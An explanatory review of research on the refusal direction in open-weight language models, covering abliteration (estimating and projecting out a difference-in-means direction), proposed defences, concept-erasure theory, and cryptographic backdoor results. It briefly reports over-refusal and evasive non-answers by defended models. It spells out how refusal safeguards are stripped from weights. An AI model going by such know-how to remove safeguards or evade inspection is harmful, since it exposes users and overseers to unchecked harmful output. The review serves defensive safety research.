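# Can a hidden refusal feature in an open-weight language model withstand attackers who search for it?

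## How refusal is located and removed inside an open-weight model

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, such as a request for malware. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can also filter inputs, limit the rate of requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues note in *INSEP* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, inspect and change them. The download doesn't include the other safeguards, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

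Refusal is weak protection in many open-weight models because it depends heavily on one internal signal, which anyone with the weights can estimate by simple averaging and then delete. This deletion is popularly called abliteration. According to *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), public sites already host thousands of models with their refusals removed. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed defences that hide, replace, disguise or spread the signal. Most of these defences were first tested against one simple attack, and it is much less clear how well they withstand an attacker who keeps searching.

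### Activations and the difference in means

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba). Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its values on a particular prompt are the activations. By the end of the prompt, the activations must contain whatever the model will use to begin its reply, including whether to refuse.

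A white-box attacker, meaning someone who can read and edit the weights, can record all of this. To find out what changes when a request is harmful, researchers use contrast prompts: one set of harmful requests (how to break into a building, say) and one set of harmless ones (two benefits of going to college). They average the activations over each set and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

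This is the difference in means. Averaging washes out most of what varies from prompt to prompt within a set, such as topic or phrasing, and leaves what the two sets consistently differ in. Now let u be r rescaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces each activation h with

h − (h·u)u

where h·u is the amount of h that lies along u. The new vector has nothing left along u, and everything at right angles to u stays as it was.

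Suppose, in two dimensions, that activations average (3,1) on harmful prompts and (1,1) on harmless ones. The difference between these means is r = (2,0), and the unit vector in that direction is u = (1,0). The harmful mean has a component of 3 along u, so removing that component gives (3,1) − 3(1,0) = (0,1). The harmless mean has a component of 1, and removing it gives the same point, (1,1) − 1(1,0) = (0,1). Adding r to the original harmless mean instead gives (1,1) + (2,0) = (3,1), which is the original harmful mean.

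The projection moved the harmless mean too, so ablation can have side effects on ordinary requests, and anyone who uses it has to check for them. The projection also equalised only the averages, so if harmful prompts scatter more widely than harmless ones along the second coordinate, that difference remains.

### What the founding experiment found

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested removing and adding a refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed many candidate vectors and kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts. Removing it had to suppress refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and other behaviour had to stay nearly the same. They therefore chose the direction by its effects, not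 just by how well it separated the two sets of prompts.

The removal test used 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused. With the direction removed, the models refused less often and produced unsafe replies. The addition test used 100 harmless instructions, which the models began to refuse once the direction was added. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The first test is evidence that refusal depends on the direction, and the second is evidence that the direction is enough to cause it.

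Arditi and colleagues also showed that writing the projection permanently into the weights is mathematically equivalent to applying it at run time. They ran several standard benchmarks on the edited models and found little damage beyond the loss of refusal. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where the largest model of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some change there is unsurprising because the questions cover misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

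Attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the attacked model answers, varied much more. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% with its default system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation) and 79.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can omit those instructions, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model. Comparing success rates across papers also requires care, because the same edit to the same weights can produce very different rates under different test conditions.

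Removing refusal still works on newer models. Muhamed and colleagues tested undefended versions of six models from six families and averaged the results from three automatic judges. The most resistant model, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 1.3% of harmful requests before removal and 66.5% after. Qwen3-8B went from 8.5% to 90.7%. Adding a refusal direction seems to have a less uniform effect. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), it generally raised refusal rates, but the effect was large in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

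The single-direction claim is that each tested model has at least one direction with these two effects. Other directions can have the same effects, and later work has found several. Arditi and colleagues call their result more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They allow that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal specifically, or have no clear interpretation. They also warn that the finding may not extend to models they did not test. The account seems to be incomplete for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering such a model's activations works less well when the written reasoning stays fixed, and that a compliant chain of thought has some influence even without steering. In those models, the written reasoning and the residual stream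 jointly carry refusal.

### Three meanings of "recovering the feature"

People tend to say an attacker has "recovered" a hidden refusal feature when they mean any of three different things. The attacker may be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's activations, find the direction that causes refusal, or stop the model from refusing. Evidence that an attacker can do one of these is not evidence that they can do the next.

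Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones is the least demanding task. Researchers usually do it with a probe, a small classifier trained on recorded activations. A linear probe separates the two classes with a flat boundary, while a nonlinear probe can use a curved one. One common score is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

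A linear probe's high accuracy on its training prompts can mean very little. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open-weight models and trained linear probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive. The probes reached 100% accuracy at every layer examined. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, the probe in Qwen3-8B still reached 100% at all but the earliest layers, because a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling of 48 points in 4,096 dimensions. The difference appeared only on prompts held out from training, where accuracy was about 50% with shuffled labels and 73 to 100% with the true ones. Even the claim that a model's activations separate two kinds of prompt therefore needs a test on prompts that the probe has never seen.

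Finding the direction that causes refusal is harder, because a direction can track harmfulness without causing the model to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted one refusal probe to activations after a rescaling step inside the network and another to the activations before that step. The two probes were equally accurate, but the direction from the second had half the causal effect.

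The best evidence for distinguishing harmfulness from refusal comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from the last token before the reply begins. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The models normally answer "No" for harmless requests. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction led them to answer "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In Llama-2 the two directions were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean identical directions).

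Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on compliant replies to make them accept harmful requests. The models complied, but their internal harmfulness reading on those requests hardly changed. A harmfulness probe would therefore have looked just as good after the models stopped refusing as before. So being able to read harmfulness in a defended model is not enough to switch off its refusals, and a defence that stops a probe from detecting harmfulness may still leave refusal open to attack.

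Intervening on a direction with a proven causal effect may still not stop refusal. The model may be able to refuse by another route, such as a second direction or its written chain of thought, or the direction may act only at the last step. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes its refusal direction as a way to control the place where the model writes its commitment to refuse, but not the earlier computation behind that commitment. Refusal can also stop without anyone having found a direction, through fine-tuning or through damage so severe that the model no longer produces sentences.

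Frank ranks the evidence in four levels, from weakest to strongest: separation on the training prompts, separation on held-out prompts, a change in behaviour when somebody intervenes on the signal, and an analysis of how the intervention fails. Nonlinear probes belong in the two lowest levels. An attacker can turn a linear direction directly into a weight edit, but there is no obvious way to do this with a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations. Brugere and colleagues know of no weight-editing attack that estimates refusal nonlinearly, although they think one is likely to appear.

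### The threat model, and four ways to defend

The defence papers describe roughly the same threat model. The attacker has the defended model's weights and a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and works offline. The defender acts once, before release, and cannot recall or patch the copies afterwards. Brugere and colleagues also assume that the attacker has unlimited computing time and that the defender never sees the attacker's prompts.

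Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which defence the developer applied. They invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy understands its design. An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to adjust the search. In cryptography, the defender still has a secret key. The closest equivalent for a published model is the undefended original, so these defences make sense only if the original has never been public. Truong (2026) says explicitly in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that an attacker who can get the unprotected weights will simply strip refusal from those.

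The models tested, such as Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, do not meet this condition, because their undefended versions are already available to anyone. The defence comes too late for these models, so the experiments only test how it might work on a later release.

The threat model also leaves out fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues exclude it because they regard public editing tools as the easy route that most people take, and Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate threat with its own literature. Both are reasonable ways to divide up the research, but a defence could pass every test of this kind and still fail against an attacker who retrains the model. A stated threat model can also include attacks that the experiments don't test. Brugere and colleagues grant the attacker considerable computing time, but they did not test one who re-optimises the direction against the defended model.

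Within these limits the defences follow four ideas:

- AMRA, Truong's method, replaces the refusal signal with small random vectors and corrects the later layers that read it.
- DDO, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, misleads the attacker by adding a large decoy signal on harmful prompts, so that the difference in means points mostly at the decoy.
- INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues, trains harmful and harmless activations to overlap along the difference in means, while further training terms hold the model to its original refusals and its original answers.
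- Other defences spread refusal more widely, for instance by training the model to keep refusing after someone has removed a direction, or to carry refusal at many token positions.

The defender cannot erase the signal, because the model needs it to refuse. The signal has to remain somewhere the model can use it but the attacker's estimate cannot capture it.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

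Some papers report attack success rate, and others report a harm score, which is a classifier's rating from 0 to 1 of how far a reply fulfils a harmful request. Both measures need a judge to evaluate the replies, and judges make predictable errors.

The oldest way to detect a refusal is to look for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues combined this method with a safety classifier because the two can disagree. A model asked to prove that the Earth is flat may explain that it is not, which is harmless but counts as a non-refusal. Another model may apologise and then supply the harmful content anyway. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a phrase matcher against an independent judge on 160 replies. The matcher was right about 97.9% of the replies it labelled refusals, but it caught only 57.5% of all refusals, since models often decline without using any of the listed phrases.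 Under the strongest steering, where the text collapsed into repetition, the matcher's agreement with the judge fell to 50%.

When a model replies with gibberish, the reported result depends on which judge the researchers chose. A phrase matcher counts the reply as a success for the attack because it contains no refusal, while a harm classifier counts it as a success for the defence because it contains nothing harmful.

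Blanket refusal can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Latent adversarial training (LAT) defends a model by training it against disturbances to its internal activations. When Muhamed and colleagues applied LAT to Yi-1.5-9B, the attack success rate after removal of the refusal feature was 0%. But the defence left the model barely usable. It answered only 0.4% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 98.0% for the undefended model, and its score for conversation quality fell from 7.92 to 1.00 on a ten-point scale.

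Evasion is subtler. Brugere and colleagues quote a model defended with ART, another trained defence, that a user had asked for help with a controversial blog headline. It replied that it was not sure what the user meant and asked to hear more. The sentence is fluent and harmless, and no use to anybody. To catch such cases they measure coherence (the share of replies that are well-formed text), directness (the share that answer the question) and over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts that the model declines), along with MMLU for general capability. They then combine these with the average harm score:

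composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score retained

The capability term is capped at 1. Taking the minimum of the three behavioural measures prevents a defence from making up for a failure on one with strength on the others. If only a fifth of a model's replies address the question, its composite score cannot exceed 0.2, however low the harm. This keeps a broken model from ranking first, though a reader who cares mainly about preventing harm might weight the terms differently.

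Brugere and colleagues report both average and maximum harm across several attacks, and the difference matters. The average indicates how broadly a defence works. The maximum matters because an attacker who holds the weights can try every attack and keep the one that works, so a defence that stops four attacks but fails against a fifth does not stop that attacker.

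## What theory says about hiding a feature from linear and nonlinear readers

Whether an attacker can find a hidden refusal signal depends on what the attacker can compute from the activations. A reader is any function that guesses from the activations whether the prompt was harmful. A linear reader scores each activation with a weighted sum of its coordinates. A nonlinear reader can also combine coordinates in other ways, such as by multiplying them together.

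Most of the relevant theory comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a property such as gender from a model's internal vectors so that no classifier can use it. Defending refusal is harder than erasure in one respect, because the model must keep using the property that the developer wants to hide. It is easier in another, because the developer can retrain the model, while most erasure methods only edit the vectors that a finished model produces.

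### Equal means and linear readers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the central theorem. They consider linear predictors of the form b + w·x and judge each one by its expected loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. The loss has to be convex, which means that predicting the average of two values never costs more than the average cost of predicting each. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. For harmful and harmless prompts, the theorem makes two conditions equivalent:

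- The harmful and harmless activations have the same mean.
- Under every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant, a predictor that ignores the activation altogether.

Belrose and colleagues call such activations linearly guarded.

The first condition implies the second. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean activation. If the two classes share a mean, the predictor gives both the same output there, so its total loss cannot be lower than that of a predictor that always gives that output.

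For the other direction, start from the best constant under cross-entropy and ask how the loss changes as the predictor begins to use the activations. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

−p(1 − p) r

where p is the share of harmful prompts and r is the difference in means. Unless r is zero, a small step along r lowers the loss. The quantity that abliteration estimates therefore also settles whether a linear reader can gain anything at all.

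LEACE, an eraser built on this theorem, makes r zero while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler edit, projecting out the difference in means, which Belrose and colleagues show also leaves the vectors linearly guarded. Directional ablation is the same operation, so an attacker who abliterates a model is in effect running a concept eraser on it.

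If an attacker removes a difference-in-means direction at only one layer, recomputing the difference in means at that layer on the same prompts gives exactly zero. Anything new has to come from a different layer, different prompts or a different kind of estimate. Removing the direction at every layer can leave a remainder, because changes in early layers alter what later layers compute.

### Removing one classifier after another

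*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an older method, iterative nullspace projection, which uses trained classifiers instead of means. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its output. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors can often still predict the property to some extent, so the method repeats both steps until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. For a two-valued property, each round removes one direction.

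Ravfogel and colleagues tested their method mainly on GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for English words, by trying to remove the distinction between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier told the two apart with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A neural network with a single hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which they had expected because they claimed protection only against linear readers. Oddly, another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors. So if one nonlinear reader fails to find a feature, that is only weak evidence that the feature is gone, because a different one may succeed.

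Iterative nullspace projection can remove more directions than necessary, so the number of rounds doesn't show how many directions encode the property. Ravfogel and colleagues read it that way when they wrote that dozens to hundreds of directions span gender, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues achieved comparable protection against linear readers with one projection along the difference in means. When Belrose and colleagues tried to erase parts of speech, in 18 categories, from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left a classifier above the majority-class rate.

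The extra rounds arise because a trained classifier may not point along the difference in means. Suppose the means differ by (2,0), but the points scatter so that the best classifier points along (1,1). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (2,0) − (1,1) = (1,−1), which the next classifier can still use to separate the classes. A long series of successful probes can therefore come from a single difference in means, because each round removes only part of it. For the same reason, repeated probing can overcount refusal directions.

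### Four points that defeat every average

Two classes of activations can have the same mean and still be perfectly separable by a nonlinear reader. For example, if two harmful activations lie at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and two harmless ones at (1,−1) and (−1,1), both classes average (0,0). The difference in means is then zero, so directional ablation has no direction to remove. But a reader that multiplies the two coordinates classifies every point correctly, because the product is 1 for both harmful points and −1 for both harmless ones.

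A linear reader cannot do this, but it can do better than guessing. The rule "harmful if x + y is greater than 1" gets (1,1) right and both harmless points right, and errs only on (−1,−1). That is three out of four, against two out of four for a constant answer. It looks like a contradiction of the theorem until one computes the loss. Give harmful points the target 1 and harmless points the target −1, and score each point with ax + by + c. The mean squared error over the four points works out to

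1 + a² + b² + c²

The best choice is a = b = c = 0, which ignores the coordinates and has a loss of 1. The rule above corresponds to the score x + y − 1, which matches the target exactly on three points but misses the fourth by 4. Its mean squared error is 16/4 = 4, so this one large error gives it a higher loss than ignoring the coordinates.

The guarantee therefore applies to loss, but not necessarily to accuracy. The literature uses the term "linearly guarded" for both. *Null It Out* calls vectors linearly guarded when no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the majority class. The four points don't meet that standard, though they do meet the loss-based standard in *LEACE*.

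In this example, a neural network can use four standard units to compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which equals 2 on both harmful points and −2 on both harmless ones. A model could therefore have equal means for harmful and harmless activations in one layer and still refuse correctly, because the next layer can tell them apart. But once that layer adds its result to the residual stream, the means differ again.

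### What a linear reader can still find

AUC is a third standard, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5 either. Suppose a linear score gives four harmful prompts the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 and gives every harmless prompt 0. Both averages are 0, because the −3 cancels the three 1s. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, and a random harmful prompt outranks a random harmless one three times out of four, so the AUC is 0.75.

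The guarantee also covers only the sample used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues note that a fully trained linear probe with a loss such as cross-entropy has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that sample by construction, so the check doesn't show whether the erasure holds on new data. A defender who equalises the means on one set of prompts has to test the result on others, because the attacker will use different ones.

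Less obviously, making the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts equal overall can force them to differ within subgroups. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts in a collection are about chemistry, but only 20% of the harmless ones are. Let m₁ be the mean activation on chemistry prompts and m₀ the mean on all others. If harmfulness makes no difference to the mean within either topic, the overall harmful mean is 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and the overall harmless mean is 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. These differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if the average activation does not depend on the topic.

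Conversely, if a model's average activations differ by topic and a defender has made the overall means for harmful and harmless prompts equal, the two kinds of prompt must still differ on average within at least one topic. He and colleagues prove the general version for any two associated properties. They also tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, after LEACE had erased one attribute from the whole collection, readers could still recover it within groups that shared the other attribute. Their data are images, so applying the result to refusal is an inference, but it is a reason to test defences with contrast prompts drawn from a single topic as well as from a mixture.

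### Erasing a property from nonlinear readers

The natural response to the four points is to erase the product as well, and kernel methods offer a way to do this. A kernel is a similarity function that behaves like a dot product in a larger space of features. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, includes the product of each pair of coordinates as a feature, so a flat boundary in the larger space can separate the four points. Other kernels, such as the RBF kernel, correspond to infinitely many features.

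In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied linear erasure inside these larger spaces, then trained a network to map the result back to the original vectors. They wanted to know whether some kernel captures a property so completely that erasing the property in that kernel's space would hide it from every nonlinear reader. They again used GloVe vectors with male and female associations. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel they tried could tell the two groups apart with more than 99% accuracy.

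Against a reader with the same kernel and settings, the method partly worked, reducing average accuracy to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. Against other readers, most of the protection disappeared. The table gives the accuracy of several readers after erasure with three of the kernels. Its polynomial and RBF readers use different settings from the erasers of the same name.

| Reader | After linear erasure | After polynomial erasure | After RBF erasure |
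|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| Polynomial | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| RBF | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Laplace | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The columns are nearly identical, so nonlinear erasure gave no more protection than linear erasure against a reader it was not designed for. Linear readers, those with a sigmoid kernel (49% accuracy) and those with an equal mixture of all the kernels (49 to 64%) did stay weak in most cases. But even changing the settings within the polynomial family restored accuracy to 98%. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues explain that a new kernel, or new settings for an old one, amounts to a different set of features, and that removing the property from one set does not necessarily remove it from another.

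Some of the leakage may come from the network that maps the erased features back, which only approximates the intended edit. GloVe vectors are also much simpler than a chat model's activations. But later work has not overturned the finding. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear classifiers of iterative nullspace projection with neural networks, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the general problem as largely open. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly edit vectors to defeat every nonlinear reader while preserving other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

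A defence that defeats one nonlinear probe in testing may still fail against others. Training the model against a fixed list of readers may hide the feature only from those readers.

### The argument from behaviour

Failed attempts at nonlinear erasure don't rule out a better method, but no method can hide refusal from every reader. Belrose and colleagues justify erasure by arguing that a model cannot be using a concept if no reader in some family can predict it from the model's internal state, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. A defended model does use the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so some sufficiently expressive reader must be able to find it.

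That reader is the rest of the model. Suppose the complete state at some layer determines what the model will do next. The remaining layers take this state and produce either a refusal or an answer. Run them, call the prompt harmful if the model refuses, and the result is a nonlinear reader exactly as accurate as the model's own behaviour. If the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, this reader is right 95% of the time on a balanced set. Its AUC follows from the same two rates:

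AUC = 1/2 + (refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)/2

which here gives 0.95. Any defence that keeps refusal accurate guarantees a reader at least this good, and the bound rises as the model gets better at refusing.

The model's complete state includes the residual stream at every position in the prompt, because later layers can use information from earlier positions. A probe that reads only the last token may fail because the information is elsewhere. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reader has to run that reasoning too. If the model samples its words at random, the state determines only a probability of refusal.

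The argument is stronger towards the end of the network, where a language model turns its last internal state into scores for possible next words by rescaling the state and applying a linear map. If the model opens most refusals with "I cannot" and most answers with something else, the gap between the scores for those openings is a linear function of the rescaled state, and it is larger on average for harmful prompts. By the theorem, the mean rescaled states for harmful and harmless prompts must then differ. A defence can delay the stage at which refusal becomes linearly readable, but not past the last layer unless the model starts its refusals with the same words as its answers.

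### From a reader to a working edit

The argument proves that a reader exists, but an attacker must also find it, and that can be difficult enough to make a defence useful.

In one sense the attacker already has the reader, since the downloaded model includes the remaining layers. But running them only shows whether the model will refuse, which anyone can see by typing the request. A simpler reader that isolates the part of the computation responsible for refusal would be more useful. The argument doesn't guarantee that one exists, since the shortest accurate description of how a model decides to refuse might be most of the model.

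Learning such a reader from examples could take a modest or enormous number of prompts, depending on how later layers combine the coordinates. The product of two coordinates is easy to learn. But suppose the product of a hundred coordinates, each 1 or −1, determines the class. If all combinations are equally likely, no smaller group of coordinates carries any information about the class, so a probe can't learn it by building on partial correlations.

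Even a good nonlinear reader may not give an attacker a way to edit the feature out of the weights. If the reader's boundary is curved, the direction perpendicular to it changes from point to point. *Shielded Representations* therefore computes a separate correction for each vector from the gradient of the neural classifier at that vector. This is a workable way to edit stored vectors, but it does not reduce to one fixed projection in the weights.

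Finally, the reader may track harmfulness or subject matter instead of refusal, as the separate directions that Zhao and colleagues found suggest. On a model defended with INSEP, Brugere and colleagues found that linear and kernel readers still separated the classes, but removing the best linear separator did not stop refusal. This result is compatible with the argument from behaviour, which guarantees that readers of refusal exist but not that probes will find them.

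### Properties that stay hidden from someone with the weights

The defender could more ambitiously hope to use cryptography, which can make information infeasible to extract even when the data containing it is in full view, as with an encrypted message. Belrose and colleagues raise this possibility for concept erasure in a footnote. They note that, in the worst case, a vector could encode a property cryptographically, so that no efficient reader could decode it under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

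In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved results about undetectable backdoors in machine learning models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody changes an input in a secretly chosen way. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland et al., 2026) restates the results. If the inspector can only query the model, undetectable backdoors are possible for any class of model. If the inspector also has every weight and the training data, the main result covers only linear classifiers trained on fixed random features. For these classifiers, no efficient test can tell the altered model from a clean one, assuming that no efficient algorithm solves continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers have tied to lattice problems they believe to be hard. A more preliminary result covers neural networks with one hidden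 layer, under a different assumption.

Collins and colleagues implemented the random-feature version, and their statistical tests found no difference between altered and clean models. Those tests cannot establish that every efficient test would fail to tell the models apart. That claim still depends on the proof and its hardness assumption, which they did not try to reproduce.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) addresses probes directly, using pseudorandom functions, which anyone with a secret key can compute quickly but nobody without the key can efficiently tell from random. Haralambiev assumes, as most cryptographers do, that such functions exist, and also assumes that one of them determines the inputs on which a model misbehaves. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can predict those inputs noticeably better than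 a coin toss. Haralambiev extends this to linear and nonlinear probes on activations, reasoning that a model computes its activations efficiently from its inputs. The paper presents the idea that ordinary training produces behaviour this complex as a hypothesis.

The result about pseudorandom functions does not extend to all of a model's activations, because a model that refuses according to a rule must first compute whether the rule applies. Suppose a model evaluates the pseudorandom function and stores the answer in one coordinate of its residual stream. A linear probe on that coordinate is right every time, even though the model computes all its activations efficiently. A pseudorandom function is secure only against people who lack the key, and this model's weights contain the key. The result about probes therefore needs a further condition, that somebody could compute the activations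 without the key. That may be true in layers before the model applies the rule, but it cannot be true in layers that already contain the answer.

### An attacker with unlimited labels

Someone with the weights can run the model on as many prompts as computing time allows and record which ones it refuses. The cryptographic definitions already allow for this, so these labels alone do not break the guarantees for pseudorandom functions or undetectable backdoors. A pseudorandom function stays unpredictable on new inputs even after an adversary has seen its values on many inputs of their choice. An inspector who queries a model with an undetectable backdoor can also choose the queries.

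Refusal differs from these cases because its labels follow patterns that can be learned. People recognise harmful requests, and the automatic judges that score attacks predict harmfulness from text well enough to be useful, so a learner can generalise from labelled examples to new requests. The defender cannot remove these patterns by making refusal pseudorandom, because a model that declined requests unpredictably would be useless. The backdoors in the earlier results avoid this difficulty because ordinary inputs never trigger them, but ordinary harmful requests routinely trigger refusal.

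The second difference is that in the backdoor results, someone keeps a key secret. A downloaded model has to refuse without help from its developer, so everything it needs to make the decision is in the file.

More labels will therefore tend to produce better readers of harmfulness and of the model's behaviour, but they do not identify the mechanism. A well-behaved model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, so a reader trained on harmfulness labels learns much the same thing as one trained on refusal labels. Telling harmfulness and refusal apart requires interventions. Someone with the weights can run as many as their resources allow, and the cryptographic results above do not limit that search.

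In theory, a developer could still publish the mechanism in a form that nobody can understand. Cryptographers call this obfuscation: anyone can run the program, but its inner workings stay hidden. Haralambiev cites a 2025 proof by Christiano and colleagues that, under obfuscation, inspecting a model without running it cannot feasibly reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Such proofs concern specially built worst cases. Brugere and colleagues make a weaker claim for INSEP. They say that it makes the signal harder to estimate, but that it is not an impossibility result against every attacker.

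Obfuscation would also have to prevent attackers from overwriting the refusal decision. If a hidden component computes whether to refuse and passes its output to the rest of the network, an attacker who locates that output can overwrite it without understanding the component. To prevent that, the developer would have to tie refusal to the model's ability to answer at all, so that removing refusal also destroys that ability.

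## Measurements of how many directions carry refusal

The number of directions matters to both sides. If several directions control refusal, a defence that hides only one leaves the attacker free to use the others. But if the model has backup routes to refusal, an attacker who removes one direction achieves little. A bare count can't tell these situations apart, and researchers who call refusal multidimensional may be making any of three claims:

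- Many directions correlate with refusal. Recorded activations are enough to support this.
- Many directions can change refusal. Showing this takes interventions.
- Several independent mechanisms produce refusal. This also requires tests of how the interventions interact, because two directions that each change refusal may act on the same mechanism.

Two perpendicular directions can each control refusal even when the model has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose this mechanism triggers a refusal only when the first coordinate of an activation exceeds 1.5, and a harmful prompt produces the activation (2,0). Removing the component along (1,1) leaves (1,−1), and removing the component along (1,−1) leaves (1,1). In both cases the first coordinate drops to 1, below the threshold, so the model answers.

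### Patterns in recorded activations

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations on harmful and harmless prompts in six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. They then compressed the activations with PCA, a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variation, and with t-SNE and UMAP, nonlinear methods designed to keep neighbouring points together. They scored how well the two kinds of prompt separated after compression, with 0 meaning complete overlap and −1 meaning very strong separation. At the best layer for each method, the scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP.

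This is weak evidence that refusal is nonlinear. t-SNE and UMAP tend to produce tight clusters, so some of their advantage over PCA may come from the compression itself. PCA keeps the directions along which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. A better test would train linear and nonlinear probes on the full activations and compare them on new prompts. The labels also record whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model refused it, and the comparison involves no intervention, so it doesn't show that any nonlinear structure causes refusal.

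*Refusal Steering* (2025) has a different problem. It examined a direction associated with refusal in Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model. At the best layer, the activations' components along such a direction correlated at 0.835 with a refusal score. The paper then sorted the direction's coordinates by size, found that they shrink gradually, and concluded that refusal information is spread over many dimensions. But a single direction can have many large coordinates, as the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does. The gradual decline shows that no small group of coordinates holds the signal, but it doesn't show how many directions control refusal.

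### Different directions with similar effects

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, did intervene. They computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others covered requests the model could not fulfil, requests with missing information, and harmless requests it wrongly refused. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing information or missing abilities.

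Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Every direction raised Gemma's refusal rate to at least 92% on the harmful prompts and 93% on the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction from incomplete requests was weaker. These interventions were strong, and once a model refuses nearly everything, all directions must show the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. But the trade-off also looked similar at lower strengths, which is more informative. The style of refusal did vary, with one direction leading the model to stress that it wasn't human and another leading it to express confusion.

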